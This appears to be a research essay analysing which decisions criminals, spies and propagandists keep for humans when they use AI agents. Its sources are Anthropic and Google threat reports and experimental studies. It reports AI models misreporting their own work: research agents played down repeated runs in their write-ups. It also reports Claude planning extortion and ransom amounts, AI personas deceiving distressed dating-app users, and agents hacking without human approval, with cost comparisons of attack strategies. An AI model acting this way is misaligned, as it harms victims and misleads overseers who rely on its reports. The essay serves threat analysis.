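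The operator gave Claude priorities for choosing between targets. Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points and sorted them by country and technology. During the attacks, it decided which data to take. It analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The ransom notes contained demands of $75,000 to $500,000, though Anthropic says demands occasionally went higher. For each victim, Claude drafted a plan that compared several ways to profit, such as extorting the organisation or selling its data. Anthropic's reconstruction of one plan includes an estimated chance of success and a recommendation.

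Anthropic concluded that AI was making "both strategic and tactical decisions about targeting, exploitation, and monetization" in the extortion campaign. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. Yet three months later, Anthropic said that people had directed this campaign much more closely than GTG-1002. Both descriptions can be accurate, because one person set the priorities and kept directing the attacks while the model worked on every stage, including how much to demand.

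If a 2025 model could already propose a ransom, inability is a weak explanation for why people still made such decisions in 2026. It remains possible, because a model can propose a bad ransom. Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim paid, and even the operator would have struggled to judge Claude's prices from so few cases. If each of 17 victims had a 10% chance of paying, there would be about a 17% chance (0.9¹⁷) that none paid, so a month without income would have been weak evidence about the prices. A human extortionist setting the same prices would have had the same difficulty.

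### What ShinyHunters' suspected affiliates delegated

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who gave agents general goals and let them work out the details. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work.

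These criminals seem to have chosen victims much less deliberately than the spies did. Most of one operator's confirmed break-ins began with credentials that automated searches had found in mobile apps and in developers' accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Any organisation that had left a working credential exposed could become a victim, though the operator may still have chosen among those the searches found.

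It is less clear who handled the money. After stealing more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, the operators put it on a public website to press the company to pay. Anthropic doesn't identify who wrote the demand, set the amount or negotiated in any of these cases, but its general finding about monetisation suggests that people did these things.

Some of the selling was probably automatic, though. The operator behind the credential searches also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, where customers could look up a card's details and see its owner's address on a map. Anthropic calls it an "autoshop", so software presumably handled individual sales. Other parts of the affiliates' pipelines graded stolen credentials by resale value.

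The cost of review could produce this division even if agents were equally good at large and small deals. If one victim in ten pays, a $75,000 demand brings in $7,500 on average, and a $20 review is worthwhile if it raises that average by more than 0.27%. If a stolen card sells for $10, a $20 review costs more than the sale brings in. The payment rate and card price are invented, but with almost any realistic figures, operators would have reason to review a ransom demand and let software sell the cards.

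### Trust, payment and liability among criminals

Anthropic doesn't report why these criminals kept control of the money, but the cases suggest several reasons that have little to do with how well an agent can set a price.

GTG-2002 demanded payment in Bitcoin, and no bank can reverse a Bitcoin transfer sent to the wrong address. Agents that hold money or credentials are also targets. Anthropic describes how GTG-50020 manipulated one AI company's automated evaluation system into handing over its credentials. An attacker who had done that would have good reason not to let their own agent hold a wallet.

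Buyers and sellers cheat each other as well. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised and sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. It also stole their Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers. Hughes and colleagues found no institution to protect a new venture in such a market, so knowing whom to deal with may matter more than negotiating well. An agent could keep notes on past partners, but much of what a criminal knows about them may not be in any file the agent can read.

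An extortionist also has to convince the victim that he will keep a promise, usually to delete the data after payment. If affiliates operate under a shared name, one broken promise makes it harder for all of them to collect. This is a reason for a person, rather than an agent, to decide what to promise and whether to honor it, but it is not a good reason to write the messages by hand, since the victim sees only text.

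Operators also have reason to approve deals personally because they answer for an agent's mistakes. If an agent accepts $50,000 when the operator's partners expected $200,000, the partners will blame the operator, since they can't recover the difference from the agent or take the dispute to court. The operator bears the legal risk too. One affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies it had also broken into and extorted. Doing so would have meant posing as an honest researcher to a victim and accepting a payment that investigators might trace.

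Using a monitored model to negotiate or collect payment adds to that risk, because it leaves a record with a company that shares intelligence with the authorities. Some operators may therefore do this work elsewhere, where Anthropic cannot tell whether a person or another model did it.

Most of these reasons apply to large deals between people but hardly to finding victims. They also don't explain why a spy agency, which has nothing to sell, would still have people review stolen documents. Weak judgement by AI agents remains a serious possible explanation in that case.

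### Choosing what is worth doing in research

Researchers have tested a similar judgement in AI research, where an agent also has to decide which of many possible efforts is worth the time.

The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models eight AI research tasks and let them decide which experiments to run and what to conclude. A separate agent wrote all the code, so weak programming could not hide good judgement. Each run had up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

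Efficiency was the expert's computing time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, so a model that needed 20 hours where the expert needed 40 would rate 2. Claude Opus 5.5 rated 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

This shows good judgement about how to reach a goal. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing problems worth solving as part of research taste, but their test doesn't measure it because they chose the problems themselves. In the formula for targets, the models were good at judging which attempts were likely to succeed for their cost, once someone else had decided what success was worth.

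They also had a quick and reliable measure of progress. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's rating fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had not attempted the harder version. Models were also worse than the experts at telling real gains from chance. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

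Epoch AI set a task that required more invention. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

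Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and played this down or left it out of their write-ups. An operator who let such an agent rank its own finds by value would have to discount its estimates, much as GTG-1002's operators had to discount false claims of success.

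The agents struggled only partly because they lacked ideas. Fable 5.1, a newer model that probably knew the human method from its training data, tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, also apparently from memory, but still fell short of the original.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work with no clear score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of AI credits and additional computing for experiments. The agents had to produce papers good enough for a leading conference. People who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both of which meant rejection.

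The two agents did all the engineering themselves, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they showed poor judgement afterwards. They abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests, and one that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI credits unspent. AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

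Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred.

Opus 4.8 had done much better on TasteVal, where its rating of 0.84 was close to those of the best human attempts. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that the same model can choose experiments well when it has a reliable score and poorly when it must decide for itself what counts as a good result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, offer some support for this from ordinary work. They judged models on Epoch AI's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards they apply to people.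 The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

### How far research judgement carries over

Agents' failures to invent new methods matter least for crime. Anthropic found that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, so an agent that can only adapt known methods is good enough for most misusers. A thief doesn't need originality the way a researcher does, because an old method is useful as long as it still opens a victim's network.

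Agents' trouble judging results without a clear score carries over better to malicious use, though how much depends on the misuser. An extortionist can measure success in money, but payments come slowly and rarely. TasteVal typically returned a score in under ten minutes, while GTG-2002 gave its victims 48 to 72 hours to pay and had at most a few dozen victims to learn from. A card shop gets faster feedback from many small sales, which is another reason to expect software to take over its pricing first.

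A spy agency may never get a score for a stolen document. The AI reviewers' habit of listing serious and trivial flaws together would be a handicap in sorting stolen email, because an analyst with hundreds of gigabytes of it needs to know which ten messages to read. If agents sort documents this way, the agency has good reason to keep people reviewing the documents, even after telling the agents in full what it wants.

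Research laboratories report that they already leave many decisions about direction to AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that humans made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. A small share can still include the most important decisions, as it did for GTG-1002's operators, who made only a handful of decisions per target but named every target themselves.

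GTG-2002 comes closest to a direct test of an agent's judgement in crime, because the operator wrote down the priorities and Claude followed them in making its choices. Anthropic has not published how often the operator overruled Claude's choice of victim or price, or why. That information would help to distinguish poor judgement by Claude from a change of mind by the operator.

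## Human editors and live human contact in propaganda and fraud

Like other malicious users, propagandists and fraudsters keep control of their aims and money. Many also keep editors to decide whether the model's work can go out, and other people to provide a face, a voice or a real identity for the deception. An operation can need one role without the other. For example, a dating scam might let a model send every message without human review but still hire someone to appear on a video call.

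### What the editors were checking

Four of the influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report differ sharply in how closely people controlled the content:

| Operation | What people decided | What Claude did | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-84006, aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | A committee approved content, and correctors passed drafts to managers | Wrote posts and impersonated a real activist | Two |
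| GTG-24015, Russian state media | Editors ran newsrooms that already existed | Turned source material into articles and broadcast copy | Not rated |
| GTG-54004, a political marketer in Kenya | One person fixed the topics, talking points and hashtags beforehand | Turned them into batches of 50 posts | One |
| GTG-54006, one person in Bangladesh | The operator built the program and set its themes | Wrote fabricated news in fixed batches | Three |

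The Breakout Scale has six categories for how far an influence operation spreads. Category One means that content stayed in a single community on a single platform.

GTG-84006's committee had a clear political reason to read what the model wrote. Anthropic links the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK). The operation's content replaced the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", and its first Instagram posts avoided naming the group. A model could write excellent Persian and still use the wrong slogan or name the group. But Anthropic doesn't report what the committee rejected, so we can't tell how often it was correcting bad writing instead. The operators also kept using the phrase "per our contract", so some reviews may only have checked whether a contractor had delivered the work.

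The same operation gave its shared agent files of standing instructions, which let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. The operators also had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. A committee that can approve articles before publication would struggle to approve every reply in a live chat, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked those replies.

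Ordinary newsroom practice is enough to explain why the Russian state-media cases involved human editors. Newsrooms edit human writers too, and Anthropic says the people in these cases added Claude to pipelines that were already running and professionally edited. One of these people was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. A presenter and producer at another Sputnik service oversaw a contractor's Spanish articles.

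Human control also did not always make the text more accurate. In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude correctly flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

In Kenya, the operator chose the message before the model did any work, then used Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The operator also used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands, which suggests that this division of work was a marketer's routine more than a judgement about what the model could be trusted to write.

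The Bangladeshi operator exercised the least oversight. A program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The operator collected at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories this way, or about 100 batches. Another program queued the finished videos for publication well in advance. Fact-checking would have been pointless, since the operator wanted fabricated stories and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

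The committee and the lone operator may differ on editing largely because an embarrassing post would cost them different amounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that one post in 200 is off-message and that an editor who costs $1 per post catches 80% of these. The operation then spends $250 on editing for each off-message post it catches, so editing pays only if such a post would cost it more than that. A political movement that offends its own supporters could easily lose more, while an anonymous page can delete the post and carry on. Both could therefore be right about whether to edit the same model's output.

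We can't use the operations' reach to judge whether editing helped. The Bangladeshi operation is rated higher than the one with a committee because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached a wider audience. Most of the content in Anthropic's influence cases drew little or no genuine engagement, partly because the company stopped several operations early.

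The widest reach came through established state media. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic, GTG-04001, was rated Category Four because a radio station broadcast its content daily. But established outlets didn't guarantee a large audience for each item. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output in the GTG-24015 case had about 2,000 views. With so few genuine readers, most of these operators could have learned little about whether their editors made the propaganda more persuasive.

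### The dating apps that hired real people

GTG-15001, a China-based app studio, ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas. Writing that many at one message a minute would have taken about 280 people working ten hours a day for two weeks.

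The studio also recruited gig workers and put their profiles in the same feed, with about three AI profiles to each real one. If that ratio held across all the personas, there were roughly 1,600 real profiles. The workers took live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the app was genuine.

A model weaker than Claude offered these workers three possible replies, and they tapped one, so they were not there to write better than Claude could. The studio paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. When no real person was available, its software could supply a prerecorded "video". The software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

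Anthropic describes video calls and follows as things Claude could not do. That limit applies only to Claude, and the studio was already buying image tools from other providers. It may have found real people more convincing than synthetic video, or easier to arrange. A follow from a real person's account also offers evidence from outside the app, which even a good conversation inside it can't provide.

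No one seems to have approved the personas' individual messages. When some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, the personas continued the deception. A lawful company would have good reason to have a person check replies in such cases, but the studio had much less reason to, because the harm fell on users who paid for each further exchange.

### Which parts of a romance scam stayed human

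*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of how fraudsters divide such work. It covers romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a relationship with a victim over weeks of text messages and then pushes a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

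Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into finding a victim, building trust and extracting the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on the first two stages, mostly by following scripts. The other 13% handled extraction, along with management, money laundering and technical work. Automating only the conversations could therefore replace about 260 of the 300.

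All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT at work every day. They used it to translate, polish and draft replies, which a worker then copied into the chat. Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

Later reporting describes much the same arrangement. Kinetz (2026), in *Four days to make victims fall in love*, reports that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar, used AI-based software to chat with more than 100 people at once and targeted some 50,000 in a month. Supervisors with electric batons patrolled the desks. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), Eric Huber, a fraud investigator at TD Bank, told a security conference in August that such tools don't automate the scam but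 "help some poor person do the scamming".

A worker in this position exercises little judgement, because someone pasting suggested replies into 100 conversations has no time to consider most of them. Forced labour also removes much of the incentive to automate, so the worker's presence is very weak evidence about what a model can do.

In every insider account, senior specialists took over for the final stage, which insiders said was too critical to automate. This stage involves improvising, noticing a victim's emotions and answering resistance, and one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. But the syndicates didn't trust their junior human workers with it either. They reserved it for their most skilled people, whether a person or an AI wrote the earlier messages.

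Espionage recruiters may divide their work in a similar way. In a case Anthropic calls GTG-14010, a Chinese government-aligned operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to write to potential informants in Syria and translate their replies. Anthropic suspects the results then went to a case officer, though it didn't observe this.

### A week of conversation with a hidden AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build the trust such scams need. They told volunteers to expect WhatsApp chats with two people over seven days, but one partner was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a friendly, non-romantic agenda based on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

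Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% (about ten people) installed the AI's app and 18% (about four) installed the human's. The AI also scored higher on overall trust. Volunteers sent it 70 to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, volunteers usually accepted a simple excuse.

The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who did this as part of their regular jobs. The two apps were different, so volunteers may just have preferred a productivity app to a puzzle. With 22 people, a few different choices would have changed the result considerably. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending one's savings to a stranger.

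The experiment shows that an old model could keep up a human identity in text for a week. The researchers banned calls, voice notes and video, so we don't know how the AI would have handled a demand to see its face. Insiders described brief "verification" calls with face-swapping software as routine in the compounds.

### How much human skill with words is worth

Much stronger evidence on skill comes from politics and fundraising. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations in which AI, a human or a neutral chatbot talked to a member of the public. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points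 more than they did.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers for a charity the canvassers' firm had worked for. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

AI won largely by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The accuracy of the claims had little effect on how persuasive they were.

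This matters for fraud because a scammer's AI has to pass as a person. A supposed lover who instantly answered every text with 300 words of facts would look strange. When the AI's replies were slower and shorter, people rated it as more human but its arguments as weaker. A disguised AI therefore probably loses much of its advantage over experts, but it would still match trained debaters, whom few scam compounds can hire. Misusers therefore have little reason to keep humans in ordinary conversations for their skill with words.

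The effects also fade. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This matters to a propagandist preparing for next year's election, but not to a fraudster who needs a payment this week.

A propagandist also has to get people into the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. With one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit the conversation. Another group used a chatbot that behaved normally for eight weeks, and then a chatbot openly tried to persuade them in one conversation.

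The open conversation raised support for the assigned side by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion raised it by one point, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. On a broader measure of attitudes, covert persuasion had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason is that basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the covert group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. If covert persuasion had no effect on those people, its average effect on the rest was about 0.034 / 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations. That is still a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so a passing remark must also have been much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

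Neither experiment involved a criminal operation, but Velez and colleagues' findings help explain why so much cheap propaganda found no audience. A dating app attracts people who already want to talk, while a network of fake political accounts usually has to find them, and better writing doesn't solve that problem. A radio station already has listeners, and the activist whom GTG-84006 impersonated already had contacts who trusted him. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the audience already knows.

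Human skill might still matter most in getting victims to hand over money. A charity donation of a few pence is poor evidence that a model could persuade a suspicious victim to transfer $50,000. Insiders say this stage needs their best people, and no published experiment has compared a model with them.

### Synthetic voices and faces

If people mainly supply presence, synthetic voice and video should be replacing them. For voice, the technology seems close. *SENTRY* (2026) cites a study in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated callers about 70% of the time, so about three in ten would pass as human. Those listeners were judging whether a voice was real, which someone who answers a call from what sounds like a frightened relative may never think to do. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) says the human ear can no longer tell real voices from synthetic ones.

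*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) describes voice-clone scam calls as the fastest-growing kind of deepfake harm by reported financial loss. According to *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026), the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. Those figures cover every kind of AI-related complaint, not only voice cloning, and leave out victims who never realised AI was involved.

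Fraudsters can deceive victims with video even when nobody is performing live. CaraComp's *Deepfake Korea* (2026) reports that North Korean hackers played prerecorded clips of people their victims knew, so that a call looked genuine. The US Justice Department says this helped them take more than $400 million in cryptocurrency. The clips made the false identities believable, but the hackers still had to persuade the victims to click a link or send money.

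Other fraudsters use software to change a live person's face. Agence France-Presse's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) describes romance fraud that uses real-time face-swapping and the likeness of a Dubai royal. Scam compounds also advertise for "AI models". Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* explains that these are people who charm victims on video calls while software changes their looks to match the fictional lover. One applicant asked for $7,000 a month. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* describes an advertisement offering solo scammers a service that puts real women on calls.

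Software can therefore already replace the performer's face, but the performer still supplies the charm and the reactions. This is only weak evidence that a fully synthetic caller isn't yet good enough, because a human performer can be cheap compared with the money a victim might send. If a performer paid $7,000 a month makes 500 calls in that time, each call costs $14. When a victim might send $20,000, the performer covers that cost by raising the chance of payment by just 0.07 percentage points over a synthetic caller.

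A synthetic face is also of little use when the audience can check who is speaking. In an operation that Anthropic calls GTG-84002 and links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator used Claude to write testimony about Sudan for the UN Human Rights Council. Two named people were to deliver it as independent local witnesses, and neither speech mentioned the UAE. Anthropic says in its summary that the testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. The operator could use Claude to write the speeches but still needed two real people to present them under their own names.

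## Operations that ran without human approval

GTG-1002's operators reviewed Claude's findings before they let it attempt a break-in. Google described a hacking system that skips this approval in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on the misuse of AI published on 16 November 2026. The report is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". A shorter announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promoted Google's AI security products alongside the findings, so Google had a commercial interest in calling the threshold significant.

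### What exploit_agent did by itself

An AI system called exploit_agent looks for weaknesses that software developers have just fixed. A security update can help attackers because the changes may show what was wrong with the old version. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes how exploit_agent uses several AI models to compare popular web software before and after an update, look for the flaw, draft an exploit and run it without a person reviewing it first.

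Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers fully automate the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses. Otto goes further and calls it the first cyberattack that AI ran with no human at any stage. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google's report, lists the automated steps as finding the weakness, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. After that, an intruder still has to explore the network and find something worth taking. Google found scripts for some of this later work on the same server, but Otto and Markovic list them separately from exploit_agent's automatic steps, so a person may have run them.

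People also made several decisions before exploit_agent started. Someone built it, chose the models and supplied the keys to use them. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, quotes a comment in the configuration file with instructions to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". Data about the victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, so someone probably set the scope too. A person probably also decided what to do with the stolen data, since Vanderlee's list of automated steps ends once the attacker is inside.

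GTG-1002's operators gave several approvals for each target. The operator of exploit_agent could approve every attack in advance by switching the system on.

### Whether its attacks succeeded

Google found exploit_agent on a staging server, where attackers keep tools and stolen files, that the operator had left exposed to the internet. The server also held data stolen from victims. Exploit_agent may have stolen it, but the operator could also have broken in using the password-guessing scripts found on the same server.

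Vanderlee's description implies that the system got into organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious, telling Information Age that it was "set up" to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The system is labelled a "pilot" in a comment in its configuration, so Google may have found an early trial.

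We can infer from the discovery of stolen data on a server that at least one operator thought unattended attacks were worth trying, but not that agents have become reliable at this work. A system could leave such data whether it gets into half of the websites it attacks or only one in 1,000.

It is also hard to say when attackers crossed Google's threshold. Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, reports that in April Google had not yet widely observed fully agentic attacks on a mass scale. According to Riley, Google said in its September report that it had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, but ten weeks later it had found one. Google found it through an exposed server, and a more careful operator could have been running something similar undetected for months.

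### A campaign built and run in six hours

Google's September report describes a campaign that came close to running without human approval. In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to launch a mass theft of login credentials. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that planning, building and running the theft took less than six hours.

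The criminal supplied a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for the agents, and an AI coding chatbot helped with the rest. The agents ran the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems as they arose, without manual intervention. They collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. CyberInsider reports that the September findings draw on investigations of real intrusions as well as Google's monitoring, so this case is better evidence that agents succeed in real attacks than a design found on a server.

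If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the agents took at least one credential every 11 seconds on average, including the time spent planning and building. A person could not have approved each theft at that pace. Criminals could have stolen credentials this quickly with ordinary scripts, but the agents could also build the operation and repair it while it ran.

Anthropic's Jacob Klein had called the scaffold the hardest part of GTG-1002's system to build. Anthropic now says that publicly available frameworks reproduce much of it. The six-hour campaign suggests that building a custom scaffold may no longer take malicious users long either, at least for a simple kind of theft.

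Google doesn't seem to have counted this campaign as fully autonomous, since it wrote in the same report that no fully autonomous pipeline had appeared. Perhaps the difference is that a person started this campaign for one occasion, while exploit_agent waits for new updates and attacks whenever it finds a flaw. If so, the threshold for full autonomy is whether software decides when to attack, since software handled the individual attacks in both operations.

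### Agents that worked while their owners were away

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group, left some of its work running unattended. Thirteen of its agents ran on a schedule and collected material from chosen websites, including public US military and government pages. Other software summarised and scored each item, then sent digests to a portal for people to read.

Those agents did run, but they mostly collected publicly available information. An agent that fetches a useless page wastes a few seconds and does not alert a victim's security team.

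The group's agents also kept researching new weaknesses while their owners were away. They studied security products, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the products in the group's own laboratory. One workflow identified more than a dozen possible new weaknesses in a month. The group confirmed several weaknesses that this research found in one major security product.

People stepped in once the group had access to a victim. Anthropic writes that the operators mainly developed the system, used its output and took part in intrusions, including those the automated workflows had produced. Unlike GTG-1002, the group seems to have let software find some of the ways in before people got involved.

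The same group used agents for all this work, so comparing its choices across tasks is more informative than comparing a spy agency with a thief. Its operators left agents alone with public websites and laboratory copies, where mistakes had minor consequences, and took part when agents were inside a real organisation's network. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the consequences of mistakes may not fully explain the operators' choices.

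### A design for 100,000 unapproved actions

The security company Symantec reported the most ambitious design, an agent intended to take up to 100,000 actions without approval (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). It was supposed to find targets, break in, steal credentials, install cryptocurrency-mining software and reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned.

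Approving that many actions at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, so nobody could approve each one and still run the agent as designed.

Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a honeypot, a decoy computer that imitates an unprotected AI service. The agent tried to use the decoy's AI model to plan its attacks, but the decoy never ran the agent's tools. The instructions show what the agent's author wanted it to do, but not that it could take even 100 useful actions in a row.

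Cryptocurrency mining may also let software collect the money without human help, because the software can send the earnings to an account the operator chose beforehand, whereas extortion requires negotiating with a victim.

Anthropic found another unattended pipeline in the GTG-50020 case, separate from the workflow that re-tested each finding. Here, agents attacked a target's live web applications without supervision and saved any possible weaknesses and credentials for the operator. The evidence for all these operations differs a good deal:

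| Operation | What ran without approval | Evidence of success against real targets |
|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Finding weaknesses, writing exploits and launching them | A Google analyst says it gained access; Google gave no count |
| Six-hour campaign | Searching for vulnerable systems and stealing credentials | Thousands of stolen credentials |
| GTG-10007's collectors | Gathering and scoring mostly public material | They ran on a schedule, but broke into nothing |
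| GTG-50020's unattended pipeline | Attacks on live web applications | Anthropic reports attacks, but no success rate for this pipeline |
| Symantec's agent | Up to 100,000 actions, by design | None; the decoy did not run its tools |

The six-hour campaign is the strongest case, and the design with the most planned autonomy has the least evidence that it worked.

### Speed at the price of stealth

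Google's researchers say that autonomous attack tools currently "trade stealth for velocity". Markovic says the tools leave traffic and traces of code that defenders can recognise. Google expects them to become quieter and need fewer people as models improve.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what happens after a defender notices. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, succeeds unnoticed in 2% of them and triggers detection in 10%. A person who approves each step makes only ten attempts, succeeds in 30% and triggers detection in 2%. With these invented figures, the expected number of successes is:

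| Who runs the attacks | If detection loses only that target | If the first detection ends the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, up to 1,000 attempts | 20 | 0.2 |
| Person approving each step, up to 10 attempts | 3 | 2.7 |

A thief who loses little when detected does better without human approvals, even though the agent is far worse than a person at each attempt, but a spy does better keeping them because detection would end the whole campaign. To match the person's 2.7 successes, the agent would have to cut its detection rate from 10% to about 0.7% or become much better at breaking in.

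This also explains why Symantec's design would suit few spies. If each action had a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the operation, the chance of getting through 100,000 actions undetected would be less than one in 20,000.

Waiting overnight for approval could give defenders or a rival attacker time to act first. Once a developer publishes a fix, the number of vulnerable systems falls as users install it. Speed matters even more when attackers compete. The exploit_agent server held a script for removing rival attackers' back doors, so its operator expected to find rivals on its victims' systems.

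However, attackers can move quickly and still keep some approvals. Riley describes a campaign in August 2026 against users of PaperCut, a program for managing printers. It began four days after the program's maker disclosed two flaws, probably relied on AI-written exploits, and hit hundreds of organisations. AI also compiled target lists, but it is unclear whether a person approved the attacks. Approving a list of 300 organisations in one step would have taken the attackers only a few minutes.

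### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic's 2026 misuse cases range from conversations, in which a person asks a model for help and acts on the answers, to runs that nobody supervises. Between these, some operators direct an agent through a break-in, and others give it a general goal and let it work out the steps. The same operator can use several of these approaches. GTG-50020, for example, launched some attacks target by target and left others to run unsupervised.

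Anthropic warns that how autonomous an attack is and how much harm it does are separate, because people directed some of the worst compromises at every step. In one break-in by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, agents did nearly all of the work and reached roughly 200 customers of one software provider. In another, the attacker took data from thousands of a different software provider's customers. Anthropic describes Claude's role in that break-in as helping the attacker understand the provider's systems and build tools for bulk theft.

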